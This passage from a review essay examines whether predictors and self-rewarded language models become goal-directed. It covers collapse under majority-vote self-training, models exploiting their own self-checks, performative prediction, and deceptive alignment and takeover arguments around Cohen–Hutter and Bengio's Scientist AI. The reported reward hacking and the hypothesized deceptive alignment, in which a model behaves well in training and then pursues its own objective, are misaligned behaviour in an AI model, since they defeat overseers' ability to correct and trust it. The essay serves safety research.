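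This is puzzling because a reward set by a coin toss doesn't depend on the answer, so its effects should cancel out on average, as would those of a Go reward that is the same whoever wins. The review gives three competing explanations.

One explanation is clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops raising or lowering a token's probability once it has changed by a fixed proportion in one update. If the limit is 20%, a token with probability 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08 and a lower limit of 0.72. Because a probability can't exceed 1, clipping never restricts increases for this token, but it does restrict decreases. Likely tokens therefore tend to become more likely even if the rewards are random. The Qwen model already tended to reason in a style resembling program code, which suited these problems, and according to this explanation clipping strengthened that tendency.

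Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. When researchers gave it the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

The third view is that the outcome depends on how strong the model is at the start. Its supporters argue that the clipping effect is too small to guide learning, and they report gains on models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. It also rejects contamination as an explanation for its results, because its training data are not among the sources listed for the Qwen model.

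*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, since the studies used different prompts, settings and models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that the input matters too. The researchers trained models with random rewards on strings of random tokens, and the outcomes differed sharply depending on whether the input included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. They suggest that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

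These results make the gains from votes and confidence harder to interpret, especially for Qwen models. A model that improves on a test after training with random rewards may not need an informative reward to improve on that test. The fairest evaluation of a self-generated reward would compare it with random rewards on new problems.

### What happens when the training continues

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that training a model on its agreement with itself at first worked about as well as training it on correct answers. Later, the model learned to give consistent answers instead of correct ones, and its performance risked collapsing.

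He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer to a question stays the same and every update makes it more common, the model ends up giving only that answer. For example, if a wrong answer starts with 40% of the votes and the right one with 35%, and each round doubles the odds of the majority answer, the model ends up giving only the wrong answer.

| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
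| Wrong answer | 40% | 57% | 73% | 84% | 96% |
| Right answer | 35% | 25% | 16% | 9% | 3% |

A model trained on its own majority vote can start with a good chance of being right and end up almost always wrong, even as its reward rises every round. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this failure from a vote that goes wrong because the model wrote too few answers. More samples would fix only the second problem.

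He and colleagues then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter base model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on votes worked as well as training on correct answers, and sometimes better. As training continued, agreement kept rising while accuracy fell. They tried five kinds of self-generated reward and many settings, and nearly all eventually made the model worse. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

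The model failed differently under each reward. When the reward was the total probability of an answer, the model wrote very short answers, since every extra token lowers the total. When it was average certainty per token, the model repeated itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. This resembles the surprise-avoiding agent that stood still in the maze.

The collapse also shows that these models learned to pursue agreement. A model trained on votes seems to aim for the right answer as long as agreement and correctness go together, but when they no longer do, its training keeps increasing agreement at the expense of correctness. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, warns that such failures can stay hidden because the model's own reward keeps rising.

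He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases it only became more certain of the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. In the other three its preferred answer changed, twice for the better and once for the worse.

Training on votes is safer with small sets of problems. Models trained on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable for 600 steps, while those trained on 512 or more began to produce consistent answers at the expense of correct ones. Training on 32 problems where almost every vote was wrong still improved the model on other tests. In the view of He and colleagues, a small set changes the model too little to damage its general abilities. This may explain why TTRL works on short tests, but training on small sets cannot keep improving a model indefinitely.

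Several groups have tried to make the rewards more reliable. *Co-rewarding* (2025) separates the reward from the model being trained and reports more stable results. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only when agreement is strong, and teaches the model which answers to avoid. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an outside tool, which can correct a mistake that many of the answers share.

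He and colleagues had better results when the model could check its own work. They used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote a solution and then, in response to a second prompt, judged whether it was correct. That verdict became the reward. Around step 200, the model began to exploit its own checking, and its verdicts became less accurate. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising. A version already trained to follow instructions started above 60% and reached more than 80%.

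The training worked without an answer key because checking a sum is much easier than finding one. But the researchers had told the model what counts as a solution, which is a goal signal.

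## Predictors whose predictions change what happens

All the systems described so far that steered towards an outcome had a goal signal, such as a game result, a person's request or a reward for surprise. Steering might also arise without such a signal if a predictor's forecasts influence the events it forecasts. Sutton's remark that predicting tokens doesn't influence them would then not apply, and the predictor could reduce its errors by changing what happens.

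Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, explored this idea in a 2019 story about a forecasting machine called Predict-O-Matic. An intern points out that some forecasts make themselves true, so a question can have several correct answers, and the machine must choose between them. A mathematician replies that the machine only adjusts its outputs towards what has already happened, so it may keep changing its forecasts and never settle on a self-fulfilling one. An economist compares the machine's parts to traders in a prediction market, who can profit by causing events that nobody else foresaw. Demski didn't mean any of the characters to be entirely right, and which of them comes closest depends on how the machine learns.

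### Three forecasts that are all correct

Suppose a machine announces a candidate's chance of winning an election, and voters react to the newspaper reports. If the machine announces less than 30%, the papers say she has little chance, and her real chance becomes 10%. If it announces between 30% and 70%, they call the race a toss-up, and her chance becomes 50%. If it announces more than 70%, they call her the favourite, volunteers join her campaign, and her chance becomes 90%. Therefore, only forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% are correct once the machine has announced them.

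Under the same logarithmic loss that trains a chess clone, a correct forecast *p* has an expected loss of

$$-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

| Announced chance | Real chance after the announcement | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 |

The forecast of 0.5 is perfectly accurate, yet it scores worse than the inaccurate forecast of 0.8, because a toss-up is hard to predict.

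Now suppose the machine's makers use it in many similar elections and keep resetting its forecast to the share of candidates who won. If the forecast starts at 0.6, half the candidates win, so it moves to 0.5 and stays there. This procedure corrects errors, but it never measures what would have happened after a different announcement.

If the makers instead run several machines in different elections and keep those with the lowest loss, the machines that announce 0.1 or 0.9 replace the one that announces 0.5. This doesn't require any machine to model its own effect on elections. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*, suggested that the machine's model of the world might include a Predict-O-Matic without identifying it as itself. That might stop the machine from planning its announcements, but its makers could still unknowingly select machines whose announcements make elections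 predictable.

The surviving machines steer the election towards a predictable result, which can be a win or a defeat because 0.1 and 0.9 score equally well. If favourites won 95% of the time, the lowest possible prediction loss would be 0.20, and selection would favour announcing a win. If instead written-off candidates lost 95% of the time, selection would favour announcing a defeat. Selection favours whichever announcement makes the result more certain, and that depends on how voters react.

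### An accurate forecast and the best-scoring forecast

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ be the settings of a predictive model, and let *D*(θ) be the distribution of events when people act on that model's predictions. The model's performative risk is its average loss ℓ on those events:

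$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

The settings appear twice because they affect both the forecasts and the events. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would better predict the events that the first model produced. All three correct forecasts in the election are stable, but only 0.1 and 0.9 are optimal.

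Sometimes the optimal forecast is inaccurate. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. If the forecast probability of heads is 0.5 + θ, the real probability is 0.7 + 0.1θ. The stable forecast is 0.722, which matches the resulting probability of heads. But the optimal forecast under squared error is 0.75, even though the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict, which lowers the expected loss from 0.2006 to 0.2000.

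Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is suitably curved and smooth and events don't react too strongly to the predictions. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together, but this isn't true in general. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

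*From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) distinguishes stability from optimality. Stability concerns how well a model predicts the data that its own predictions produce. Optimality also requires a comparison with the data that other predictions would have produced, and only that comparison can favour steering what happens.

Checking forecasts against results may not reveal whether a predictor is influencing events. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data even though no efficient test can distinguish their predictions from the true outcomes.

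### Why a fixed archive gives no such feedback

Let *q*(*p*) be the real chance of an event after the machine announces *p*, and let *L*(*p*, *q*) be the expected loss. If *q* changes smoothly, a small change in the announcement changes the loss by

$$\frac{dL}{dp}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial p}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial q}\,\frac{dq}{dp}$$

The first term measures how the loss changes if the event's probability stays the same. The second measures the effect of changing that probability. Ordinary training uses only the first term because it treats each recorded result as fixed. To use the second, a training procedure has to compare the losses that followed different announcements or use a model of how people respond.

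For an archive of past elections, the second term is zero because predictions can't change the recorded results, just as a chess clone's guesses can't change the recorded game. Perdomo and colleagues note that when predictions don't change the data, the stable model, the optimal model and the ordinary supervised solution are the same. A network could learn from an archive that newspaper forecasts influence voters, but influencing voters would not reduce its loss on that archive.

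If developers choose between versions of a predictor by how accurate each one was after release, the prediction loss becomes a goal signal, because it ranks outcomes that the predictions helped to cause. Some researchers seek this effect. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models work well on the distribution they induce.

The language models that began to repeat themselves when rewarded for confidence are a real example of this kind of feedback. Their confidence was measured on text they wrote themselves, and training led them to write text that was easier to predict.

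### Learners that exploit their own influence

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested which training methods lead learners to exploit such feedback. In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best forecast for both is zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error at that step, but it makes the other number exactly zero at the next step, so a forecast of zero for that number will then have no error.

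Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now made the false forecast, although the loss function had not changed. This happened more often with larger populations and more frequent selection. As in the election example, steering came from selecting by results rather than from correcting errors.

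Another test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's immediate reward by 0.5 and raises its reward at the next step by 1. The training used only the immediate reward, so the agents should have learned not to cooperate. Again, adding population-based training led many of them to cooperate.

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, sometimes failed this test even without selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it often cooperated just after cooperating, when rewards were high, and so overestimated the value of cooperating. The agent had a reward, so this result isn't evidence about pure predictors. But it shows that training a learner only on immediate results doesn't reliably stop it from acting as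 if it cared about later ones.

Krueger and colleagues largely prevented the problem in both tests by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's action went to another. This did not work well in a more complicated simulation, in which a recommendation system predicted which news articles people would click. Showing someone an article increased their interest in its topic and affected how likely they were to keep using the service. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner and also made the users and their interests change more.

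The simulated users changed even without selection, because the researchers had built that effect into the simulation. The evidence for exploitation is the change beyond this built-in effect, which appeared only in systems with more than 60% accuracy. All these environments were designed to contain an opportunity to steer, so they show which training methods lead a system to find one, but not how often one exists in real applications.

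### Predicting someone who wants to win

A predictor can also produce goal-directed behaviour without feedback from its own effects, if it predicts someone who has a goal. In the 2022 essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators that can produce many characters without sharing their goals. Evan Hubinger and colleagues examined the risks in 2023, including the possibility that a model asked to predict a future document might predict one written by a hostile AI.

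The chess clone is a simpler example, since anyone who plays its predicted moves will play towards a win. How well they play depends on which player the clone imitates, as Karvonen's experiment showed.

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be imitating humans very poorly. Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion, three of them about the behaviour the system imitates.

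One concern is that a model might treat its recent output as the beginning of a story about a superintelligent AI and continue the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so a model that accurately imitates one would describe a takeover in the story but wouldn't produce a plan that works in reality.

Another argument is that a system able to imitate human planning must contain a planning routine, which might select controlling people as the best way to reach its goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that producing a plan doesn't carry it out. If the routine plans to manufacture computers by sending emails, the plan has no effect until something sends the emails.

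They also consider the idea that "achieve this goal" is simpler to learn than "achieve this goal as a human would", so an imitator might learn to pursue the goal by any effective means. They answer that a system clever enough to take over the world could distinguish human plans from optimal ones, and that nothing in its data would look like an optimal plan to take over the world.

The point about emails is weaker for products that connect a language model to software that sends them. The other two replies still imply that such a product would do only what a human might do, but they hold only if it remains a faithful imitator. A low sampling temperature let the ChessFormers outplay every player they learned from, and reward training can take a model further from imitation. Cohen and Hutter limit their claim to imitation learning and consider some other kinds of AI dangerous.

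### A goal inside the network

A goal might also belong to part of the network instead of to a person it imitates. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues described how training might produce a "mesa-optimizer", a learned program that searches for ways to achieve its own objective. One possible danger, which they called deceptive alignment, is that the program would behave well during training so that training didn't change its objective, then pursue that objective after release.

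Such an objective could arise because it improves prediction. To predict a grandmaster's moves, a network may need to find good ones, so it might learn to search for winning moves. It would then have a standard for judging moves without ever receiving a reward, although it would have learned that standard from the grandmaster's play. Prediction training would still push the network toward the grandmaster's move whenever its search chose a stronger one.

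Cohen and Hutter discuss Yudkowsky's 2008 argument for a more general danger. To predict accurately, a system may need to decide what to think about, and those decisions need a goal, which is to predict accurately. Since control over the world helps with most goals, the part of the system that makes these decisions might seek that control.

They reply that during training, that part observes its choices affecting only the computation that produces the forecast. The simplest model of its choices that fits this experience includes their effects only until the computation ends. A model in which its choices also affect the outside world would need additional assumptions, even if the network knows a great deal about the world.

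Cohen and Hutter make a similar objection to deceptive alignment, since the deceptive part would need to believe that it continues to exist after the next training update. They also argue that ordinary training would tend to remove the deceptive part. A deceptive imitator must contain a component that correctly predicts what a human would do, and during training the deceptive part does nothing useful except approve that component's output. A constant signal could do the same job, so training would tend to put the deceptive part's weights to better use. Cohen and Hutter don't claim that this argument is conclusive. They point out that the examples of deceptive alignment in the 2019 paper involve reinforcement learning, not imitation.

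These replies are most convincing for a predictor trained on a fixed archive. But if developers select versions by their accuracy in use, a part of the network that influences the world can survive because its influence makes the predictions more accurate. That part doesn't need to understand the selection process to benefit from it, and neither did Krueger and colleagues' learners.

### A predictor designed to have no goals

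Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues want to build a powerful predictor without creating an agent. They first proposed this system, which they call Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning ways to act on the world. Scientist AI would be intelligent but not goal-directed, and its affordances would be very limited. They acknowledge that agentic behaviour could still arise in unexpected ways.

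*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more detailed design, which first separates facts from things people have said. If a chess author writes that White is winning, the training data record that the author wrote this. The network must also estimate whether White is winning, as a possible explanation for what the author wrote. A user can then ask about the position itself without getting an imitation of the author.

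The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no step may reward or select a predictor for the effects of releasing its predictions. This rules out choosing between saved versions of a predictor by their accuracy after release, the kind of selection that favoured 0.1 and 0.9 in the election example. Observations made after release may be used as training data only in a later run.

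When forecasts can influence events, the predictor estimates what would happen after each possible announcement. In the election, it would report that a forecast of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 would come true if announced. Separate software would then choose between them using explicit rules. People could inspect those rules, but somebody would still have to decide which outcomes they should favour.

The same software also asks the predictor how likely an answer or action is to cause specified harms, and blocks it if the risk is too high. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate those risks. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

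$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C\times R$$

Possible predictors are grouped by their training loss. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because training never rewards the harm. They don't measure either number for a real network. One internal fault could cause many coordinated errors, so the need for many errors doesn't by itself make a dangerous predictor rare. Bengio and colleagues reply that the dangerous pattern of answers is rare whatever produces it, including a goal inside the network, but a critic would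 question this assumption.

The design also lacks a finished algorithm for separating facts from claims, and specifies only what that process must achieve. The guarantee doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, agents built around the predictor or interactions between several predictors. The design doesn't fully solve the problem of finding out what a network has learned but can't express in words. The paper's support for Cohen and Hutter's view isn't independent, because Cohen co-wrote it.

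*AI Safety* (September 2026) described how such a predictor might fit into a larger safety system. If an AI agent proposed installing a software patch, the predictor would forecast the likely consequences, and other software would compare the forecast with safety limits before allowing the installation. The system would also need independent checks. The agent would supply the goal, much as a scoring rule supplies one to a planner.

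### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

Recent studies have measured how consistently language models pursue the goals people give them. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* tested eight commercial models in March and April 2025, all of which now have newer successors. The models had to build towers from up to five blocks whose heights they could measure only imprecisely. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

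In one test, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, though they too seemed to fall slightly short on some tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The models ranked in a similar order across tasks, which suggests that the study measured a fairly general property. The study tested only goals stated in the prompt, so it can't show whether the models had goals of their own.

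*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, could reach a goal square on a grid with walls. The model's moves became less accurate on larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or reflecting the grid or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. This is some evidence of pursuit under the behavioural test, because the model did not depend on one familiar layout.

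The researchers also added keys and doors. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, it still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the useless key in 17%. Of the moves that didn't follow a shortest path to the goal, 75% went towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of the routes, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs on these grids, compared with 75.5% on identical grids without the key.

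A system that pursued only the goal square would not have favored the key. The model may have learned this habit from text, since keys in games are usually worth collecting. Arghal and colleagues also found information inside the network about its approximate position, the goal's location and the moves ahead. Its actions broadly agreed with this information.

All the models in these two studies had received further training after learning to predict text, so none was a pure predictor, and the researchers gave them a goal in the prompt. (*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* once calls its models "base models", but they were the companies' finished commercial models.) As with the mathematics results, researchers would need to compare a base model with its reward-trained version to show how much of this comes from prediction alone.
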